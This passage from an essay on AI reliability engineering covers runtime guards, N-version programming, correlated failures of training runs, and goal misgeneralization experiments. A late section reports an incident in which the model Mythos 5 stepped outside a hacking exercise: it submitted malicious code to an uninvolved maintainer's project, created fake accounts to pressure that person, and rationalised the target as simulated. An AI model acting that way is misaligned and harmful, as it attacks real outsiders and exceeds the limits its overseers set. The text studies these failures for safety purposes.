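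One reason to take so little credit is that a learned system may have a very large number of rare faults. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail about once in a million demands. One has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. The other has 100,000, each causing a failure once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, testers will have seen nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1 per cent of those in the second. If they correct every fault they saw, the first system becomes almost free of serious faults, while the second fails about as often as before.

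### Guards that work without AI

A guard is a component that checks another component's behaviour while the system is running and intervenes when necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. Engineers can specify, review and test both systems in the usual way.

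Such a guard is well suited to misgeneralized goals because its designers do not need to know what goal the AI has learned or which inputs trigger the fault. Suppose the AI starts to fly the aircraft out of its airspace on one flight in 1,000, and the guard fails to stop one in 10,000 of these attempts. The aircraft then escapes on one flight in 10 million. By the formula for failure-free tests, it would take about 30 million flights of the whole system to demonstrate that rate at 95 per cent confidence, but only about 30,000 simulated escape attempts to demonstrate the guard's failure rate. Even if nothing is assumed about the AI's reliability, the guard's failure rate means that the aircraft would escape on at most one flight in 10,000.

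The calculation assumes that the guard was tested on escapes like the ones the AI will attempt. A guard that reliably stops an aircraft drifting slowly across the boundary may not stop one that approaches it at full speed. The AI's behaviour determines the guard's operational profile, so engineers still have to find which of the aircraft's physically possible escapes are hardest to stop.

Designers can sometimes change the task to make a simple guard possible. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus needs AI to recognize cars and pedestrians if it shares the road, but not if it runs on its own fenced track.

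Designers can also use several layers. In a nuclear power station, an operational control system runs the plant. If conditions leave a safe range, a limitation system intervenes while keeping the plant running. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest reliability target. The limitation system is still valuable because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

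### Guards that need to recognize what is around them

A self-driving car is harder to guard. A guard built from conventional software can calculate whether a manoeuvre would cause a collision if it has the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. But those positions come from an AI perception system. If that system fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard won't have the pedestrian's position either and will allow a manoeuvre that would hit them.

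One alternative is an emergency brake with its own simple sensors. It handles only some accidents, and false alarms make it unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

One proposal is to add a middle layer between the main system and the emergency brake. It would also use AI but be simpler than the main system and built differently. Suppose the main system classifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unknown obstruction at the last moment and stop the car abruptly. The middle layer would not try to classify the object, so it could change lanes early as a precaution.

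Adding sensors does not help if a self-driving car combines their outputs badly. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers now have better ways of combining sensors, but say nobody knows how to provide assurance of how these methods will behave.

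They compare eight ways of arranging the components.

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure its safety? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI perceives and acts without a guard | No |
| 2. As 1, with a conventional backup guard | Yes, but its interventions may be crude |
| 3. As 1, with an action guard that uses the AI's perception | No, because perception errors mislead the guard too |
| 4. Both of these guards | Yes, and the backup should intervene less often |
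| 5. As 3, but the action guard has a different AI perception system | No, though it may help |
| 6. As 3, but two different perception systems build one shared model of the surroundings | Weakly |
| 7. As 6, with a conventional backup guard | Yes, with fewer interventions than in 4 |
| 8. As 7, with several backup guards, each for a narrow set of conditions | Yes, and the backups can be less crude |

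Every arrangement that engineers can fully assure includes a conventional backup. Bloomfield and Rushby use diverse AI components mainly to reduce how often the backup has to act. If two perception systems each failed once in 10,000 demands and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this calculation because some situations are difficult for any system to interpret, and they know of no feasible way to validate independence.

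### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without communicating, and the versions run side by side. A system with three or more versions can follow the majority, and one with two can respond safely when they disagree. For example, in a Swedish railway system near Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

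The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment that tested whether versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that analysed radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the same tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

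Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed. That total was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

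About half of the faults occurred in more than one version, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault affected versions from both universities. Several programmers had misunderstood the same points of geometry or computer arithmetic, and Knight and Leveson did not find the specification to blame.

Versions with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Programmers had to consider two possible angles to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer forgot the same angle. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. Four other programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. This fault made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them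 fail on the same input only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than widespread misconceptions, so that the remaining faults are the ones programmers tend to share. If the same is true of networks, testing each one separately before combining them would remove many of the faults that diversity could have dealt with, leaving shared faults that it could not.

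Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson stressed that their result did not show that N-version programming is useless. Judging by their counts, it can help a great deal. The average version failed on about 702 of the million tests, and the average pair failed together on about 13, although fewer than one joint failure would be expected if the versions failed independently.

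The benefit is smaller when three versions vote, because any two of them can outvote the third. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) used the same data to argue for diversity where failures are costly. In a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, Hatton estimated that three-version voting was on average five to nine times as reliable as a typical single version. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the average gain as an order of magnitude, but adds that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. The averages are also sensitive to one poor version, which accounted for about half of all the failures.

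A second version may not be worth its cost even if it improves reliability on average. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) agreed that diverse software is more reliable on average. But Daniels and Tudor say that Littlewood and his colleagues denied it is always more cost-effective than a single version, because its cost-effectiveness depends on how often the versions fail together. Daniels and Tudor point out that Hatton had never claimed diverse software was always more cost-effective.

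Aircraft makers have also disagreed about diverse software. Airbus used it in the A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements. Diversity cannot correct such mistakes, since every team works from the same requirements.

Developers also cannot easily show that two versions are independent enough for a very demanding target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level. Testers would need about as many tests to show that two versions almost never fail together as to demonstrate the pair's reliability directly.

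### Why independent teams fail together

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains why versions can fail together even if their developers work completely independently. Littlewood and colleagues give the derivation. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen team would produce a version that fails on x. As before, Q(x) is the probability of receiving x in use. The average probability of failure on demand for one version is then

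E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x), summed over all inputs x.

Now suppose that two teams work independently. For any particular input x, the probability that both of their versions fail is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²]

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Assuming independence leaves only the first term. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so the average pair is less reliable than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others.

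For example, suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, with a difficulty of 0.1, and that no version fails on the rest. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. If two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 10⁻⁶. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times higher. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the other version fails with probability 0.1 rather than 0.001.

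This result is an average over all the pairs that teams might have produced. Two particular versions may have trigger regions that are identical or do not overlap at all. Developers with only two versions cannot estimate θ(x), so the model explains the problem but does not give them a figure for their own system.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the same reasoning gives

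P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, but unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If each method in the example had its own 1 per cent of hard inputs and the two sets did not overlap, the versions would never fail together. If the methods shared half of their hard inputs, the probability of a joint failure would be 5 × 10⁻⁵. To do as well as versions that fail independently, they could share at most one hard input in a hundred. Using different methods is therefore worthwhile if it changes which inputs are hard, but many differences between teams may not change this.

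### Training runs as versions

The same model applies to neural networks if each training run counts as a version. Then θ(x) is the share of runs that produce a network that fails on x. Suppose that a wrong goal causes failures on a particular one in a thousand inputs, and that 90 per cent of training runs learn that goal. A single network fails with probability 0.9 × 10⁻³. Two networks from separate runs fail together with probability 0.9² × 10⁻³, or 0.81 × 10⁻³, so the second run prevents only a tenth of the failures. If the networks failed independently, this probability would be 0.81 × 10⁻⁶.

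Voting can even make matters worse. The figures below are for a region of the same size, but the share of runs that learn the wrong goal varies.

| Share of runs with the wrong goal | One network fails | Two networks both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

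If most runs learn the wrong goal, a network with the right one will usually be outvoted. Stopping whenever two networks disagree is then safer than following the majority, but it catches the fault only if one of the two has learned the right goal. If 90 per cent of runs learn the wrong goal, that is true of only 18 per cent of pairs.

The benefit of diverse components therefore depends on how often separate training runs learn the same thing. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random choices made in the final training stage. On new examples like those in training, they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The copies were also tested on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer"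 and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues found the problem in image recognition, medical imaging and several other fields, where networks with equally good test results could behave very differently in new conditions. This gives some support to diversity, because disagreement between two such networks could warn an operator that something is wrong. However, even the best copy of BERT got a third of the reversed sentences wrong, so the other copies must have made many of the same errors.

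Research on larger language models is less encouraging. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures.

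Goel and colleagues also reported in 2025 that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that a language model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. A second language model may therefore be a poor guard for the first, particularly if both are among the best available. These studies concern wrong answers to questions, though, and do not measure how often separately trained models learn the same wrong goal.

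Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, ten versions from one model are like versions from ten teams with the same training, so an input that is hard for one version is likely to be hard for the others.

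Changing the random seed is the easiest way to make components differ, but it leaves the training data and rewards unchanged, so the new network can learn the same misleading coincidences. Using a different company's model with a different architecture should help somewhat, though less among the most capable models. Independently collected training data may help more, because it is likely to contain different coincidences. For example, one CoinRun agent could train on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and another on levels where it is always at the left. If both learn the wrong goal and the coin is then placed in the middle, they will run in opposite directions, and comparing them will reveal the problem.

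A developer who knew about that coincidence would move the coins. Independent data is most useful against coincidences that nobody has noticed, but developers cannot know how many unnoticed coincidences two datasets share. Datasets drawn from the same parts of the internet may share many.

Components differ most when they have different tasks and use different technology. The aircraft's navigation system learns nothing from the AI's training data and only has to calculate a position, so it has no obvious reason to fail when the AI pursues a wrong goal. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if engineers have enough evidence that such a guard is probably fault-free, they can make very strong claims for the whole system. Two channels that use different sensors also have less in common than two that interpret the same camera image.

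### Systems without a clear safe output

The aircraft is easy to guard because engineers can say exactly where it may fly. Other AI systems produce results that conventional software can check, even if that software could not have produced them. A scheduling program, for example, can verify that a timetable does not put two trains on the same track at once. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it then doesn't matter how the AI produced the timetable. Checking works less well for very original designs, which the checking tool may be unable to assess, and for business or military strategies, which nobody can reliably check in advance.

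General-purpose language models are even harder to guard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, consider models that do computer work such as programming, research and correspondence. Correct results for such work are difficult to specify or check, yet mistakes can have serious consequences. The hazards also depend on how the model is used, which its developer may not know. For example, if someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, a guard may be unable to tell whether the user is a person writing in a second language or a student committing plagiarism.

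Stopping is not always safe. A train can usually halt safely, but an AI agent that stops halfway through transferring a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. A model that refuses every doubtful medical question will sometimes withhold advice a patient urgently needs.

Many developers build protection into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this can help but would not rely on it in a safety case. The same network interprets the request and decides whether to refuse it, so if it misinterprets a harmful request, it may also fail to refuse it. They recommend external checks that the builders of each application can design for its particular hazards. These checks will often need AI themselves, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to provide only weak assurance.

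People can act as guards too, but they tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely, and they can misunderstand the situation. In 1989 an engine failed on a British Midland Boeing 737 near Kegworth in England, and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew that on earlier models the cabin air came from the right engine, so they shut that one down. On the model they were flying, it came from the left engine, which was the damaged one. Several instruments correctly showed damage to the left engine, but the pilots kept believing the right one had failed, and 47 people died. Someone who supervises an AI agent may be just as slow to give up the belief that it is pursuing the intended goal.

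Where guards are inadequate, Bloomfield and Rushby turn to resilience. They want governments, companies and citizens' groups to monitor the effects of AI on society so that they can detect problems early and adapt. This may work for faults that cause many small, visible failures, but a misgeneralized goal that appears only when a system has unusual power or little supervision might not cause any small failures before a serious one.

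Bloomfield and Rushby consider guards infeasible for artificial general intelligence and say that safety would depend on the system's goals matching ours. They believe such systems are a long way off, so they give more attention to everyday failures. If they are wrong about the timing, the problem of learned goals will return sooner, in a system that their preferred methods cannot protect. They also think resilience is not enough when a failure would be irreversible. There they would use resilience methods only to detect near misses and give early warning, so that people could impose controls before the system reached a critical stage.

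## Whether learned-goal failures are fixed triggers or noise

Developers who want to remove an AI system's failures need to know whether they come from a fixed trigger or from chance. If a model fails every time it receives a certain kind of input, developers can look for that kind of input and retrain the model on it. If it fails at random, about equally often on every input, there is no particular kind of input to look for, but asking the model again may be enough to get a good answer. Designers of a safeguard don't need to know which kind of failure they face, because the safeguard has to stop both.

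In engineering, a systematic failure has four properties: it is deterministically linked to a cause, it recurs under the same conditions, it can affect every copy of the product, and only a change to the design or something similar removes it. Misgeneralized goals are called systematic only by default, and only experiments can show which of the four properties they have.

### A deterministic link to a cause

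In CoinRun, the agent seems to have learned a preference for moving right, so it fails when the coin is somewhere else. But every training level also ended at a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which explanation was right by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

Their training method also uses a second learned component, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates peaked just before the wall and fell after the agent passed through it. The same training run therefore produced two different wrong goals, and the one that controlled the agent's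 movements was "go right".

Langosco and colleagues found similarly specific causes in other games. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent still went to the corner. In another game, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of a level trying to reach the on-screen pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying.

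They also tested whether their formal definition could distinguish this behaviour from incompetence. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that a given path came from a goal-directed agent rather than a device without a goal. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old position after they had moved the goal, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a route and got lost when they changed its starting point.

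The definition of goal misgeneralization excludes most random failures, so it is unsurprising that the known examples look systematic. It is less clear how many failures of current AI models are of this kind.

### Repetition, and presence in every copy

A single failure in a level does not show whether the agent would fail there again. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there.

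The other 11 per cent could have two explanations. The agent might choose partly at random in every maze, or it might always choose the gem in most mazes and always choose the line in a few, perhaps because of where the objects are. Both would produce the same average. Testers would have to run the agent several times in the same maze to tell which explanation is right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) measured how likely a language model was to give each kind of reply. They showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the unknown values in an expression and then evaluates it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when an expression had none, it tended to ask a pointless question first, such as "What's 6?" It behaved as though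 its goal was to question the user at least once before answering.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they paired it with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot too, even though it lost reward and could observe the loss. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck instead.

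If a network has learned a wrong goal, every copy with the same weights has it too. Langosco and colleagues also saw the same behaviour across several training runs, although Shah and colleagues note that random starting weights can affect which goal a network learns. Unlike copies of the valve program, copies of a language model that share a fault do not always fail together. If the model has a 0.4 chance of failing on a request, two copies that sample their replies independently have a 0.16 chance of both failing.

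### Removal only by redesign or retraining

Replacing the CoinRun agent with another copy would not help, but retraining did. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin wherever it was, and randomizing more levels helped more. The original fault was not quite total, since even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

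In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese during training within a region in the upper right corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who trained a mouse with a similar fault, in effect mapped its trigger region. They changed only the position of the cheese across 122 levels, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same. As they improved the training method, or added training levels with the cheese away from the corner, the mouse did well with the cheese in more positions. Retraining shrank the trigger region gradually rather than switching the mouse from a wrong goal to the right one in a single step. A developer who tested only a few positions could easily have missed what was left of the region.

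Wrong goals can also be a matter of degree. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Picking up a shield earned no reward but protected the agent from a monster. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so its goal lay between the intended one and the worst one that fitted its training. Training in 100-step games fixed the problem.

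An agent that keeps learning may correct its own goal, but only if the damage from its mistake can be undone. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down all the trees. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered.

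### ISO 21448 and systems without a fault

Car makers classify such failures differently. ISO 26262, the automotive standard derived from IEC 61508, covers hazards that arise when part of a vehicle malfunctions. But a driver-assistance system can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, for example if its camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards.

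The standard calls the weakness in the system a functional insufficiency. Either the specification is inadequate, perhaps because nobody considered some situation, or the technology cannot perform well enough. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun, that activates the weakness and contributes to dangerous behaviour. In these terms, the CoinRun agent's preference for going right is the insufficiency and the misplaced coin is the triggering condition. The agent has not broken down, and its training software worked correctly.

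Part of the disagreement is over words. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, which is broad enough to include an insufficiency. But the choice of standard also affects what engineers do next. Under ISO 21448, they search for triggering conditions, improve the system or restrict its use, and then drive or simulate enough to support a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a manufacturer may set a target number of driving hours without a dangerous event. Engineers thus treat the weakness as a design problem and also measure how often it causes problems, two activities that IEC 61508 mostly keeps separate. ISO 21448 also does not require the triggering condition to cause a failure every time.

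The word "insufficiency" fits learned goals less well because it suggests a system that is not good enough at its task, like a camera that cannot see in fog. The CoinRun agent had all the skills it needed to reach the coin.

### Consistent bias and run-to-run variance

The failures of language models are often less orderly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of the error of current models comes from consistently doing the wrong thing and how much from doing different things on different attempts. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

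error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error, summed over all tasks

Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues calculated it from whether a model's code passed automated tests. If a model fails one such test with probability f, the error is f, the squared bias is f² and the variance is f(1 − f). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, or 1 − f. A model that always fails the test scores 0, and one that fails it a tenth of the time scores 0.9.

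The study tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real programming problems, and questions about how a model would act in safety-relevant situations. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Because longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, the study also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

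Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as model size increased. On the hardest questions, they stayed as inconsistent or became more so, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

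Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, averaging repeated answers is a powerful remedy. They took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Repetition is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually cannot undo its first attempt.

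These results are good evidence that much of the error in current models is noise, but weaker evidence against misgeneralized goals. The tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched the intended ones reasonably well. They did not look for conditions in which a proxy and the intended goal favour different actions. If someone ran the CoinRun agent 30 times in a level where the coin had been moved, most of the error would presumably be bias.

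Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the model's departure from its training objective, which would include goal misgeneralization. The second is the training objective's departure from what the developers wanted, as with a badly specified reward. They suggest that as models improve, the first part and the variance may both shrink, and the second part would then make up most of the error.

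A high incoherence score also does not rule out a fixed cause that produces failures only some of the time. If a single learned preference makes a model fail 40 per cent of the time in one situation, the incoherence there is 0.6, so most of the error counts as variance even though every failure has the same cause. A rare failure scores close to 1 whatever produces it. This does not account for the results on reasoning length, since the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. In the coding tasks, longer attempts spread about the same amount of failure over more tests, instead of failing the same tests every time.

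### The replayed attack

Researchers were able to study such a cause in a capable agent after an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving models hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most severe case, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone uninvolved in the exercise. It then created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

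Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). From this figure alone, one might attribute the attack to unlucky sampling.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from a point just before the model submitted the malicious code. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software around it regularly replaces the earlier text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from that point and removed words that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer of the project was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued for up to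 50 turns, while another program simulated the internet's replies. They ran this test 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 continued the attack. With all 16 in place, it continued in all 25 runs. The formula for failure-free tests also applies when every test fails. If the probability of attacking had been below about 0.89, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing an attack in every run.

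The clarifications did change the model's answers when the researchers stopped and questioned it. With about four clarifications, it replied more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It had the relevant information and could draw the right conclusion, but it did not act on that conclusion during the task.

A direct instruction worked better. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Under IEC 61508, a change of operating procedure is one of the remedies for a systematic failure. This change clearly reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them. The results also depended on the model. Ten models together continued the attack in 42 per cent of their runs, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never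 did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid reasons that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid reason they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of simulation, although many human programmers keep such a file. Random errors would sometimes have suggested that the maintainer was real. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think it was probably directed at completing the task.

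It is harder to say whether the underlying fault was a misgeneralized goal. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, in which case the rewards would be part of the cause. They also suggest that training in good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test either explanation because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

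To find out whether the incident was a one-off, they also built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six models did so in 8 per cent or less, and two of them never did. Some of the low figures are less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 made no attempts, but its reasoning mainly mentioned practical obstacles and not the harm or the limits of the exercise, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Anthropic's newer models mostly cited harm or scope, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment.

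Mythos 5's average of 60 per cent could come from always attacking in 60 of the exercises and never in the other 40, or from a 60 per cent chance of attacking in every run. Järviniemi and colleagues ran each exercise five times with this model, which is enough to tell these extremes apart. In the first case, all five runs of any exercise would end the same way. In the second, about 91 per cent of the exercises would have mixed results.

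### Triggers that raise the chance of failure

Some triggers make failure more likely without making it certain, so they fall between fixed triggers and pure noise. Conventional software has such faults too. Two parts of a program may update the same record, and the result may depend on which finishes first. The program fails only when both parts are busy, and even then only some of the time, but engineers still treat the fault as systematic because they can find the missing safeguard and add it.

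In a language model, chance may act early in a run. The full hacking exercise led to unsanctioned actions about a fifth of the time, but once Mythos 5 had reached the point of submitting malicious code, it almost always continued. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Järviniemi and colleagues chose a starting point from a run that had already gone wrong. Still, they are consistent with sampling determining whether the model forms a certain plan or belief, which then determines what it does. A failure that looks random given only the original request may have a nearly fixed trigger in the model's intermediate text. If so, a monitor that reads this text could stop the run before the attack.

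The probability of failure on demand does not distinguish failures concentrated in one context from failures spread across all inputs, because it averages the failure probability f(x) over every input x. Suppose one model fails with probability 0.4 in a context that makes up one input in 100,000, and never fails otherwise. Another fails with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶ on every input. Both fail four times in a million uses on average, and testers would need about 750,000 random inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure from either.

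| | Failures in one rare context | Failures spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance of another failure if testers replay a failed input ten times | 99.4% | 0.004% |
| Failure rate with a majority vote of three replies | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Failure rate with a filter that blocks 99% of inputs from the rare context | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Failure rate if the context grows to one input in 100 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

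Voting almost eliminates the evenly spread failures if the replies are simple enough to compare and the model samples each one separately. It reduces the concentrated failures by only 12 per cent, because at least two of three replies are still wrong 35 per cent of the time in the rare context.

For the concentrated failures, developers should look for the context in which they occur. Once they know it, they can filter it out, retrain the model on it and check the result with only ten tests in that context, which would reveal the original fault more than 99 per cent of the time. For the evenly spread failures, filtering inputs is useless and no small set of tests will show whether a repair has worked.

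The concentrated failures also become a thousand times as frequent if the rare context comes to appear in one input in 100. An attacker who discovered the context would need two or three attempts on average to cause a failure.

Testers who have seen one failure can therefore learn more by replaying the same input than by drawing another at random. If the failure recurs, they can change one feature of the input at a time and measure how the failure rate changes, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their clarifications. If it does not recur in ten replays, a trigger that raises the chance of failure to 0.4 or more is very unlikely, but a weaker one remains possible. A chance of 0.01 would still be 2,500 times the average rate in the example, and testers would need about 300 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure again.

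## Whether tests can reproduce the conditions of use

Replaying an input helps only after somebody has seen a failure. To find the first failure, or to estimate how often the system will fail in use, testers need inputs drawn from the operational profile. Engineers could simulate the demands on Sizewell B's protection system, but the developers of a general-purpose language model have no list of demands to simulate. People ask these models for poems, tax advice and database repairs, and they often make requests that nobody anticipated.

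### Sampling an open-ended profile

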